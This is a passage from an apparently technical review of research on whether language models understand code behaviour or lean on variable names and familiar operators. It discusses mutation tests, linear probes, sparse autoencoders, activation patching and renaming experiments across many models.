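One of their examples is very close to `f`. A function finds the largest sum along a path down a triangle of numbers, and at each step it compares two neighbouring numbers and adds the larger. When the condition tested whether the first number was greater than the second, StarCoder, one of the ten models, correctly added the first. When the condition tested whether the first number was less than or equal to the second, StarCoder wrote the same line, so the function would add the smaller number each time. StarCoder made this mistake even though the name `max_path_sum` was still visible and indicated that the function should find the largest sum.

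To score a model, Hooda and colleagues let A be 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and take the average change:

mutation effect = average of |A(edited) − A(original)|

The score leaves out problems that the model fails in both forms. A model that the edit never affects scores 0. Because the score uses an absolute value, an edit that turns a failure into a success counts as much as one that does the reverse, so the score measures instability and not only loss of accuracy.

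The if-else flip changed the outcome in 16 to 25 per cent of cases on short exercises, depending on the model, and in 26 to 33 per cent on harder problems from programming contests. Some of this is probably general instability, because swapping two statements whose order does not matter also changed the outcome in about 5 to 13 per cent of cases. The flip had a clearly larger effect than the swap for every model.

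Larger models were less affected by most edits, but size helped less with the if-else flip. The effect of random variable names on contest problems fell from 29 per cent in the smallest version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) to 17 per cent in the largest (70 billion). The effect of the if-else flip fell only from 29.7 to 28.6 per cent.

Hooda and colleagues also changed variable names in two ways. Replacing them with random strings changed the outcome in 12 to 25 per cent of cases on the short exercises. Shuffling the existing names among the variables had a larger effect on nine of the ten models. One would expect this if the models use the names as evidence, since shuffled names are misleading rather than just uninformative like random strings.

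Another edit tested co-reference. Where a program assigned a new value to an existing variable, Hooda and colleagues gave the variable a new, random name from that point on, so that a model had to track which of the two names held the current value. On contest problems, this changed the outcome in 18 to 34 per cent of cases. The short exercises had only 22 such pairs, too few to say much.

They then looked for a sign that familiarity lay behind the errors. In StarCoder's training data, `>` was 3.8 times as common as its opposite, `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by 16.9 points, while the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.5. The other two pairs of opposites showed the same imbalance:

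| Common operator | Rare operator | How much more common | Drop from common to rare | Drop from rare to common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `==` | `!=` | 3.9 times | 13.2 points | 7.4 points |
| `>` | `<=` | 3.8 times | 16.9 points | 1.5 points |
| `<` | `>=` | 2.2 times | 5.0 points | 0.0 points |

The two replacements are equally demanding logically, so if a model worked from the meaning of the operators, its performance should drop by about the same amount with either one. Three pairs and one model are limited evidence, but it is hard to explain the result without frequency.

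### Paired edits on newer models

More recent studies have used such edits to test much stronger models, though on tasks other than naming. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested output prediction, in which a model has to predict what a program returns. It applied both of the swaps that Ahmed and colleagues used with a hidden operator, along with two other edits that preserve the program's meaning. Accuracy fell from 99.24 to 76.40 per cent for GPT-5.2, but only to 95.79 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt told the models to give the answer without any extra information, which may have left GPT-5.2 little room to work through the code.

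Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, report far larger drops, including a fall from 97.1 to 29.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 when they moved the last pass of a loop outside the loop. These figures probably overstate the problem. All nine of their models, from the weakest to the strongest, kept between about a quarter and a third of their original score under that edit. The share would probably vary more if the edit were testing how well each model understands loops. Perhaps only about 30 per cent of the programs had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures, which would explain the similar results. The drops for exchanged branches may have the same cause, so it seems safer to rely on Spiess and colleagues.

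Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) used both kinds of edit in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write unit tests for Java and Python programs. The meaning-changing edits altered one line on average, for instance by replacing `+` with `-`. One changed what a variable does, turning a loop that adds each `x` to `total` into one that uses `total` as the loop variable. The meaning-preserving edits altered 2.4 lines on average and included empty loops, misleading names and rewritten comparisons.

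One program reads n strings and counts how many are distinct. Haroon and colleagues changed the loop so that it ignored the last string. GPT-5.2, which saw only the edited program, wrote a test that supplied ten distinct strings and expected the answer 10, but the program printed 9.

Across all models, an average of 66.5 per cent of the tests passed after meaning-changing edits and 78.9 per cent after meaning-preserving ones. The pass rate before editing was 100 per cent because the study kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests all passed. A second set for the same, unedited program might well have included some failures, so part of each drop may be unrelated to the edit. The 12-point gap between the two kinds of edit is more informative, and suggests that the models often missed a change in meaning, although the meaning-changing edits altered less of the text.

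More than 99 per cent of the tests that failed on a changed program passed on the original. Haroon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reproduced behaviour memorised in training, which is possible because the programs came from a public collection. But the same tests would fail if the models had instead inferred the program's purpose. A loop that reads all but the last of n strings looks like a mistake, and a competent programmer might also write a test for what the code was evidently meant to do.

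Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a naming test in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They asked models to describe a program in words before and after a small change to its behaviour. A person then read the two descriptions and judged whether they revealed the change. One method, `get_min`, returned the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element at the front. After the edit it returned the last element, but GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest.

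GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3 per cent of the changes made to 50 short Python programs, which people had written for a benchmark meant to be absent from training data. The figure for GPT-5.2, released about two years later, was 85.3 per cent. The improvement was largest for changes to comparisons and other operators, from 44 to 88 per cent. Even allowing for the different task, this is a big advance on the models that Hooda and colleagues tested. The improvement may not extend to larger programs. In a separate set, GPT-4's score fell from 76.5 per cent for single functions to 17.3 per cent for programs that run several tasks at once, and Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on those.

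When GPT-5.2 did detect a change, it described the code as faulty in nearly half of the cases. It must therefore have inferred something about what the code was supposed to do, as well as what it did. This is useful for finding bugs but complicates a test of naming. A model that detects a reversed comparison in a method called `get_min` could reasonably keep the name `smallest` for a variable inside it and report a bug.

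Visible names can also mislead a model about what a function does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a function `randomNum` with two parameters called `min` and `max`. The names suggest that it returns a number between the two, but it returns a number between `min` and `min` plus `max`. In 26 of 30 answers, a language model gave the range that the names suggest. After the experimenters changed only the parameter names, to `a` and `b`, it made that mistake in 1 of 30. The model could work out the range from the arithmetic, but it usually didn't when the names suggested an easier answer.

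The eight versions of `f` should therefore keep placeholders for every name, including the function's own. Nothing in the code then suggests that a version computing a minimum was meant to compute a maximum, so an apparent bug can't justify a model's choice of the name `largest`.

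## Looking for the variable's role inside the model

Editing a program shows whether a model's answer follows the program's behaviour, but it doesn't reveal information the model computed but left out of its answer. A model can give a variable the wrong name while describing it correctly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with `attraction`, and it can produce a good name just by matching a familiar line. To separate these cases, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer.

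### Probes and what they might learn by themselves

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for every token, and the next layer reads this list and adds to it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that experimenters train on these lists. To look for variables that keep the best value so far, they would collect h for many variables, label the ones that do this job, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

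score = w · h + b

is high for those variables and low for the rest. If the score is also right for variables that played no part in the training, the activations contain information about the role in a form that is easy to read.

A probe finds only the property the experimenter chose, but a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, learns features without labels. It is trained to approximate h as a combination of a few of its many thousands of features. People infer what a feature stands for from the text that activates it. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, one feature is active both in code that finds a minimum and in a sentence about finding the lowest fares.

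A standing objection to probes is that they may learn to work out a variable's role themselves. Activations retain some information about the words the model has read, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples might learn to infer the role from that information. Its success would then reveal little about the model. A linear probe is less able to do this inference itself, because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

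Another common check, used in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. A probe that still scores well must be fitting noise. But shuffling removes any connection between the labels and the program, so a probe that scores poorly on shuffled labels might still be computing the real ones from the text.

### Giving the same commands new meanings

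Jin and Rinard designed a control for this problem. Their small model wrote programs that steer a robot around a grid, and probes could partly read the robot's state from the model's activations midway through a program. The sceptical explanation is that the activations hold only the starting grid and a list of commands, which the probe has learned to carry out.

If so, a probe should learn to carry out the same commands equally well under different rules. Jin and Rinard kept the model and its activations unchanged, changed what the commands mean, recomputed where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to predict the new states. In one version, they swapped left and right turns. In another, they reassigned all five commands, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward and `move` turned it left. The scores below combine accuracy on the robot's position, its direction and whether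 it faces an obstacle.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings. In the second half of training, the drop in probe performance from swapping left and right also grew as the model became better at writing correct programs. Both results are hard to explain if the activations hold only a list of commands.

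It is less clear how much of the original score is due to the model. Swapping left and right is the fairer control because the new rules are as easy to follow as the old ones, and the two-layer network lost only 1.7 points there. But a small loss is also expected if the model does represent the robot's true direction. Obstacles aside, the swapped path is a mirror image of the true one, so a probe could convert one into the other. Reassigning all the commands avoids that problem and causes a larger drop, but four of the five commands then turn the robot instead of two, so the drop may only mean that the new states are harder to work out. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model represents some of what its programs do, but it doesn't show how much.

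### Eleven jobs a variable can do

The robot programs had no variables. Vasson and colleagues looked for the roles of variables in five models trained on ordinary text and code: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. They took the roles from Jorma Sajaniemi's work on the psychology of programming. He described them in 2002, initially based on textbook programs.

| Role | What the variable does |
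|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps the value it starts with |
| Stepper | Goes through a predictable series, such as 0, 1, 2 |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure, such as the elements of a list |
| Follower | Takes its values from another changing variable, often one step behind |
| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest value met |
| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value met so far |
| Gatherer | Accumulates the effect of many values, such as a running total |
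| One-way flag | Has two possible values and changes at most once |
| Container | Stores elements that the program can add or remove |
| Organizer | Stores elements that the program only reorders |
| Temporary | Holds something briefly |

In `f`, `v` is a most-wanted holder, `x` is a walker and `xs` is a fixed value. A single operation is often not enough to identify a role. For example, a variable that grows on each pass is a stepper if the amount is fixed and a gatherer if the amount comes from the data.

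Vasson and colleagues wrote rules for all eleven roles and had a program apply them to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. About half of the 3.5 million variables received a role, usually "fixed value", and only 1,499 were labelled most-wanted holders. One person then labelled a sample of 660 variables without seeing the program's answers. In that sample, the program found every most-wanted holder, and about 90 per cent of its most-wanted holder labels were correct, but it missed more than half of the most-recent holders. A probe trained on these labels learns the roles as the rules define them, which for some roles only roughly matches how a person would label them.

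#### Matched pairs and renamed variables

The test paired each variable that had a role with one that lacked it. Both variables came from the same language and were of the same kind, such as parameters. The code around them was as similar as possible in length and in its number of loops and assignments. The 4,238 pairs covered every language except Ruby.

A model that processes code from left to right has not yet reached `x` when it processes `v` in `v = x`, so its activations at `v` cannot reflect the assignment. The experimenters therefore inserted another mention of the variable, such as `print(v)`, just after the line and read the activations there.

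They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a variable with the role gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.906 to 0.913, depending on the model, while the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder reached only 0.722 to 0.782. A probe that combined 64 features did nearly as well as one on the full activations, so information about a role seems to be spread over many features.

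Vasson and colleagues also trained two lexical baselines, classifiers that use only short sequences of characters. One was given the variable's name and the other the code up to the inserted mention. The probes beat both for every role, but the margin was small for most-wanted holders. The probes' average precision for that role, another measure of ranking for which chance is 0.50, was 0.95, against 0.90 for the code baseline. A line like `if x > v: v = x` is apparently almost enough to identify the role of `v`, which makes `v` a poor variable for showing that a model represents roles.

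In a test with 100 pairs for each role, replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The name baseline fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. The probes therefore relied little on the variable's own name, although other names and any comments stayed in place and could still have helped.

#### Edits that remove the role

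Vasson and colleagues also used paired edits. For instance, in a function that times a piece of code repeatedly, they changed `total += result` to `total = result`, so the variable held the latest time instead of the sum. Language models reviewed the edits, leaving 1,698 pairs.

The probes gave the original a higher score than the edited version in 81.3 to 87.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 75.0 per cent for the code baseline, a simple classifier that uses only the characters. This is probably the study's most useful comparison, since the two versions share nearly all their text. A stronger text-only classifier might narrow the gap.

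Yet the same probes classified 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables as still having their old role.

The two results are compatible because ranking depends only on the difference between two scores, while a decision compares a score with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the original scores 0.9 and the edited version scores 0.7. The ranking is right because the edited version scores lower than the original, but the decision is wrong because 0.7 is still above the threshold.

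Vasson and colleagues had set the thresholds on ordinary pairs, where the variable without the role is usually very different from the one with it. The edited `total` still starts at zero, changes inside a loop, and gets divided by the number of runs at the end, all of which is typical of a running total. The probes seem to respond to both the role and the code that usually surrounds it, so changing one operator lowers the score, but not below the threshold.

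A higher threshold would reject more of the edited variables, but it might also reject genuine ones. If a second pair scored 0.6 and 0.3, each original would score higher than its edit, but no single threshold could separate the two originals from the two edits.

The problem is clearer in the Gemma feature that was active for lowest fares, which was automatically labelled "highest or lowest extremes". It separated most-wanted holders from other variables fairly well (AUROC 0.848), but did slightly worse than guessing at separating them from edited variables that had lost the role (AUROC 0.474). It seems to respond to code about extremes, whether or not the variable still holds one.

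#### Asking the models directly

Vasson and colleagues gave twelve models a piece of code and the definition of a role, and asked whether a particular variable had that role. The best, Gemma 3 27B, was right 72.1 per cent of the time after seeing eight worked examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Gemma 3 12B reached about 66 per cent. Before renaming, the probes averaged 83.0 per cent across the five models on the pairs used for the renaming test.

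This suggests that the activations contain more information about roles than the models can output when prompted. But the comparison is rough, because the test items differed and the probes were trained on more than 5,000 labelled pairs. The models were also base versions, without the further training that makes a chat assistant good at answering questions.

### Changing the activations

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Vasson and colleagues did this while three Gemma models wrote solutions to short Python problems. They used sparse autoencoder features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the activations. They either added the direction for a role at every token the model wrote or removed it entirely from the model's computations.

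Removing a direction made the role disappear from the program in 244 of 387 trials, but only 21 of those 244 programs passed their tests. A program with a broken loop no longer has a stepper, so the role may have disappeared just because the intervention broke the code. Removing random features produced almost as many working programs without the role. The chosen features had an advantage of 1.3 to 3.7 points for removing a direction and 0.9 to 1.9 points for adding one, and all the confidence intervals included zero.

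The intervention had some successes, but all six cases that the researchers drew at random failed their tests. In one example that they selected, Gemma 3 4B had originally answered a problem with only `return 0`. With the direction for most-wanted holders added, it wrote a working search that kept the item with the highest count. In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for the intervention strength that changed roles most often without an overall loss of correct programs on a small set of problems. The best strength was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role.

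The study therefore gives no good evidence that models use these directions to decide what a variable will do, and only weak evidence that they don't. The unmodified models solved only 14 to 67 of 121 problems, and pushing the activations in one direction throughout a whole program is a crude intervention. The models also had to write code, whereas in a recovery test they name a variable. An experiment closer to the recovery test would remove the direction for most-wanted holders while a model names `VAR_1`, and check whether it still chooses `largest` over a name like `total`.

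### Following a value from one variable to another

To recognise the role of `v`, a model has to track which value the variable holds. Researchers call this variable binding, and interventions have given much clearer results on it.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small model on 17-line programs made of assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`. The model had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. That variable could be up to four steps from its number, and other chains of assignments served as distractors. The trained model answered more than 99.9 per cent of new programs correctly.

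To find out how, they ran the same program twice, changing the 8 to another digit in the second run. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one token and one layer at a time. If the answer changed to the new digit, the activations at that place carried the value. This showed the number passing from one assignment to the next in successive layers. They also found the small parts of the activations that encode the digit and the variable's name. Swapping only those parts had the expected effect in 92.17 per cent of cases for digits and 87.08 per cent for names. A probe alone could not have shown that the model uses these parts, because a probe doesn't change the model's computation.

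Early in training, the model gave digits more or less at random and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent, mainly because it began answering with the number on the first line, which was often correct because of how the programs were generated. It learned to follow the chains only later. The finished model still usually took the answer directly from the first line when it was there, and followed the chain when that shortcut would have failed. A model can therefore have both a general method and a shortcut, and a correct answer on a program where the shortcut works does not show which one it used.

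Larger models trained on ordinary text also seem to combine several methods. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine such models retrieve paired items, such as who loves pie after reading "Ann loves pie". The models used the pair's position in the list of pairs, the word "pie" itself, and a kind of direct pointer to "Ann". As the list grew, position became unreliable for items in the middle. If models track variables in code similarly, names should be harder to recover in functions with many variables, so reporting scores by the number of variables would be sensible.

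In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) used real Python and JavaScript code to search Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for attention heads that link a variable's use to its definition. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Zhao and Du then hid one use of a variable and disabled the eight heads with the strongest links. On Python, Qwen's score fell from 0.890 to 0.853, compared with 0.882 when they disabled eight heads at random. Llama's fell from 0.335 to 0.265, compared with 0.295 for random heads. These heads help the models track which variable is being referred to, but both models kept most of their accuracy without them. The models also only had to choose an existing variable, not name one.

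Copying activations can also show where a misleading name takes effect. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions with variants in which a name or comment contradicted the code, such as "odd" where the code selects even numbers. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters often predicted the output that the misleading words suggested. The researchers kept only functions that caused a conflict in at least one of the four models, so the study does not measure how common such errors are. Copying activations between the consistent and contradictory versions could shift a model's preferred answer, and most of the effect came from the changed words and a few later tokens. Unlike the role directions, these activations clearly influenced the model's answers.

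### Right inside, wrong in the answer

Binding experiments also provide the best evidence that a model can compute correctly and still answer wrongly. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs with randomised names and single-digit answers. At each layer, they compared whether a probe could read the right answer with whether the model's remaining layers could use it. For the second test, they moved the activation into a prompt that contained the question without the code, and let the model finish from there.

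In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, more than a third of the model's depth. Sometimes the answer never became usable. In other cases it became usable, but later layers lost it. When Chen and colleagues put the earlier activation back at a later layer, the model gave the right answer in 47.8 per cent of those cases, so there the probe had found information that the model could use.

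When a probe recovers a value that the model gets wrong, the information may already be present in the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes six models that tracked a variable's value through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one far more often than chance. But the right value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the scores the model assigned to its possible answers.

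The same approach failed on real code. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran solutions from two programming benchmarks and trained probes to read a variable's final value from the activations of four models. The probes did about as well as guessing among the values in the prompt. On a related task about the contents of boxes, probes read an item's starting location much better than its final one. A test of a probe for `v` on the list 3, 7, 5 would likewise need to distinguish the computed maximum from the 7 in the prompt.

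### Without access to the activations

People who use a commercial model through a website or an API usually cannot see its activations, and they cannot assume that results from open models apply to it. Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 15 billion parameters. A role that a probe can read in Gemma 3 12B may take a different form in a much larger model, or be easier to find.

Researchers can still learn a good deal from a model's outputs without using a probe. For example, a model that names all eight versions of `f` correctly must be combining the clues, not just adding them up. That conclusion is about what the model does with the information, which a probe cannot show.

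A wrong name, by contrast, does not show that the model lacks the information. Researchers can check by asking the model what the variable does or, where the service reveals probabilities, by looking at the next few names. A model that ranks `largest` just behind `result` has probably picked up more than its first answer suggests. If neither check finds evidence of the role, the model may still have represented it and lost it before the output, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost some of its digits, and further questioning could not settle whether it did.

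When a model recovers the right name, interventions like those of Wu and colleagues could show whether it followed the variable or took a shortcut. But they require access to the model's activations, and theirs worked on a small model built for the purpose. For a commercial model, it is more practical to choose programs in which a familiar line of code would suggest the wrong name.

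## Comparing name recovery with tasks that do not depend on names

Anyone who can use a commercial model can ask it what `f` returns for the list 3, 7, 5. The answer is 7 whether the variable is called `v` or `largest`, so output prediction is a useful check on name recovery. Consistent renaming should make no difference to a model that works out its answer from what the code does. If a model's answers get worse when the names are removed, or shift towards what false names suggest, it relied partly on the names.

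A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so one changed answer is weak evidence. The experimenter has to compare accuracy over many programs, each tested with its original names and with new ones. The choice of new names also matters, since a model could do well with placeholders but badly with misleading names.

### Predicting outputs after renaming

Le and colleagues tested output prediction on 37 Python classes and 96 solutions to programming contest problems, all chosen for their complicated control flow. They renamed everything in four ways and told GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick to reason step by step. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

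| Names | Example | Classes | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Numbered placeholders | `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | long runs of similar characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field | `glucagon_d6` | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| False descriptions | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Renaming clearly hurts performance. Misleading names did the least damage on the contest solutions and about as much as placeholders on the classes, although they should do the most if the models simply treated names as accurate. The look-alike strings did the most damage, taking Llama 4 Maverick from 80.2 to 56.4 per cent on the contest solutions. Those strings remove the meaning of the names, but they also make variables hard to tell apart, as they would for a person. Much of that drop therefore probably comes from losing track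 of which occurrences refer to the same variable.

Replacing names with placeholders is the cleaner test, and it lowered scores by four to seven points on average. Individual models varied a lot. DeepSeek V3 lost less than a point on the contest solutions, and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better on the classes with placeholders than with the original names, which suggests how noisy a test with 37 programs is.

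Part of the loss may come from weaker recall of programs the models had already seen. Le and colleagues gave the same programs new inputs, chosen so that the correct output changed, and counted how often a model gave the old output from the published dataset. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with false descriptions. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. The counts are small, but it is hard to see why a model would give the old output unless it had seen it before. The familiar names apparently helped the models recall the programs.

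Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a public benchmark of short Python functions. They replaced the original names with names from 50 popular Python projects, favouring common ones, so that the new names looked natural but had nothing to do with the function. All 14 models did worse, by 4.3 points on average. GPT-5.2 accounts for a good deal of this drop. It fell from 99.24 to 75.75 per cent, while the other 13 models lost an average of 2.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99.24 to 98.37 per cent, which could easily be chance.

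GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy is poor evidence that it relies heavily on names in particular, because other changes also lowered its accuracy. It fell to 79.61 per cent when Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs but not the code, and to 76.17 per cent when they changed neither and only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. (With those instructions, the model predicted an error that did not occur in about 4 per cent of the cases it had previously got right.) Almost any change to the question brought accuracy down to between 75 and 80 per cent, so the original score of 99 per cent is probably the one that needs explaining. The model may have learned the answers to these exact questions, since the benchmark is public, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

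Spiess and colleagues used each service's default settings and do not report how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did by default. If it reasoned less than GPT-5 Nano, that could explain why the smaller and older model fell only from 97.20 to 93.88 per cent. Spiess and colleagues guess instead that compressing the smaller model made it more robust. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with the amount of reasoning fixed to decide between these explanations.

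Strong models also cope with renamed code when they translate it. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate programs from four languages into Python and tested whether the translations behaved correctly. They used five forms of obfuscation, two of which were plain renaming. GPT-4.1 passed 92.9 per cent of the tests on the original code and 90.0 per cent on the obfuscated code. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3 to 90.5 per cent, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-14B dropped from 71.8 to 59.6 per cent.

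I would not put too much weight on the 90 per cent.

The benchmark's problems have been public for years, and the input could include the problem statement along with the code, so a model may sometimes have translated from the statement or from memory.

### Summaries and misleading names

Summarizing a program is a less clean test than predicting its output, because a good summary says what the program is for, and the names often carry that information. Le and colleagues had GPT-4o score summaries against reference descriptions. After renaming, the scores for whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 for GPT-4o's summaries and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3's. The scores for contest solutions changed little, from 73.4 to 70.1 for GPT-4o and from 77.5 to 78.2 for Llama 4 Maverick.

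Most of this difference comes from the kind of code. Names had a median length of about eight characters in the classes and about two in the contest solutions, where programmers mostly write `n` or `s`. A contest solution also does little besides run its algorithm. One function compares the characters at opposite ends of a string and writes the smaller into both places, and models described it as making a palindrome whatever its variables were called. A class that manages a business process may have no such recognisable algorithm. Its purpose may be like the name `hottest`, which nobody can work out from the code of `f`, although a reader can work out `largest`. So a worse summary after renaming does not show that a model failed to follow the code.

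Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found a better way to use descriptions. They replaced the names in one piece of code with names from an unrelated piece, then asked models to choose between a description that matched the code and one that matched the names.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
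| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

With placeholders (middle column), the last three models chose correctly more than 98 per cent of the time, so the code contained enough evidence and they could use it. When false names pointed to the other description, the same models were wrong in between a fifth and just over a quarter of cases. The false names therefore outweighed evidence that was sufficient when the names were merely uninformative.

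The same thing happened when models had to finish a function. In one example, the visible code began computing the mean absolute deviation of some numbers by dividing their sum by their count. Shen and colleagues had renamed the function `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5-turbo completed it by counting the even and odd numbers. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because a function's name is also the only statement of what the programmer wants. A programmer given half a function called `even_odd_count` might reasonably decide that the first line was the mistake.

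Misleading names did much less harm when a nearby line determined the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the types (such as list or integer) of 317 variables, chosen so that the surrounding code determined the type. Hiding a variable's name or replacing it with a misleading one changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and no change was statistically significant. However, this task was easier than choosing a description, and only one variable's name changed while the others stayed informative.

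Shen and colleagues recovered only part of the loss by telling the models that names might have been altered and asking them to substitute placeholders before summarising. The summary scores are crude, since they count words shared with a reference description. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 14.97 on otherwise intact code with placeholder names. When the tokens were in random order, so that the code no longer did anything, it scored 15.04.

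All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5-turbo is much weaker than the models people now use to read code. The experiment is easy to repeat, and the choice between two descriptions would be the part most worth repeating on current models.

### Names as evidence for people and models

Shen and colleagues themselves give a good reply to the criticism that models rely on names. Names are legitimate evidence and usually accurate, so a model that ignored them would lose useful information. The mistake is to trust a name when the code contradicts it.

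Names can help even with output prediction. A reader who traces every step correctly doesn't need them, but for one who is short of time or likely to make a mistake, `largest` is a good hint that the answer will be 7. Renaming should therefore reduce accuracy somewhat for any reader who doesn't trace every step, including humans.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, gave 50 computer science undergraduates 75 minutes to answer 12 output-prediction questions each with pencil and paper. The questions came from 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript. No student saw more than one version of the same function. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same functions to seven small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for the students and the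 two best models.

| | Original names | Meaningless names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Meaningless names made almost no difference to either model, while false names lowered their scores by 12 and 11 points. The students' score fell by only 2.4 points with false names, but the margin of error on that drop is about 12 points either way, because it is based on 131 answers for the original functions and 121 for the versions with false names. The students could therefore have been misled as easily as the models.

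The students' results differed by language. In JavaScript, meaningless names lowered accuracy from 29 correct answers out of 67 to 10 out of 47. In Python, accuracy rose from 24 out of 64 to 31 out of 59. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess, and that removing those names made them read the code more closely. That may be true, but the rise in Python is small enough to be due to chance, and there were only ten functions in each language.

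Le, Nguyen and Nguyen draw the bolder conclusion that the most experienced students, whom they call experts, reason from structure. This group's accuracy rose from 40.5 per cent (17 of 42 answers) with the original names to 55.6 per cent (15 of 27) with false ones. A difference of that size would occur fairly often by chance. The "experts" were undergraduates, grouped by how much experience they said they had.

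In most versions, students who answered correctly tended to respond faster than those who answered wrongly, but with false names they tended to respond more slowly. This fits with quick readers believing the names and slower ones checking them against the code.

Some of the same questions were also hard for both the models and the students. For the four models trained to reason before answering, the rank correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three, it was close to zero. But shared difficulty doesn't imply a shared method, since a long loop is hard to trace by any method. The models' scores also understate what they could do, because they average over 21 prompts, some of which forbade reasoning or cut it off after 50 tokens.

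### Familiar operators with new meanings

Renaming variables leaves the familiar meanings of operators unchanged. In nearly all the code a model was trained on, `>` means "greater than", so the model may predict the usual result of `if x > v: v = x` whatever the variables are called. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that familiarity by changing what the operators mean.

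They defined a small language that resembles C and gave models its rules in formal notation along with each program. In one condition, the rules exchanged the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `>` meant "less than". Under such rules, `f` would return 3 for the list 3, 7, 5, and the right name for `v` would be `smallest`. In another condition, symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual operators and keywords. A model that follows the rules it is given should handle both conditions. The programs adapted from human-written code also had random strings for variable names, so models could not use the names as clues.

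Under the ordinary rules, the best of 11 leading models predicted the variables' final values correctly for up to 90 per cent of programs. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the meanings changed and the programs became more complex. The changed meanings may not explain the whole drop, because the typical program also grew from 19 lines in the human-written set to 794 in the computer-generated set. When the models had to list every execution step, most got nothing right, and the best reached 35 per cent.

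*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* used an easier task, in which a model only had to predict whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On the short human-written programs, swapping the operators' meanings lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points, and using new symbols lowered it by 32. The three strongest models' results with one of the two sets of formal rules are more interesting.

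| Model | Ordinary meanings | Meanings exchanged | New symbols |
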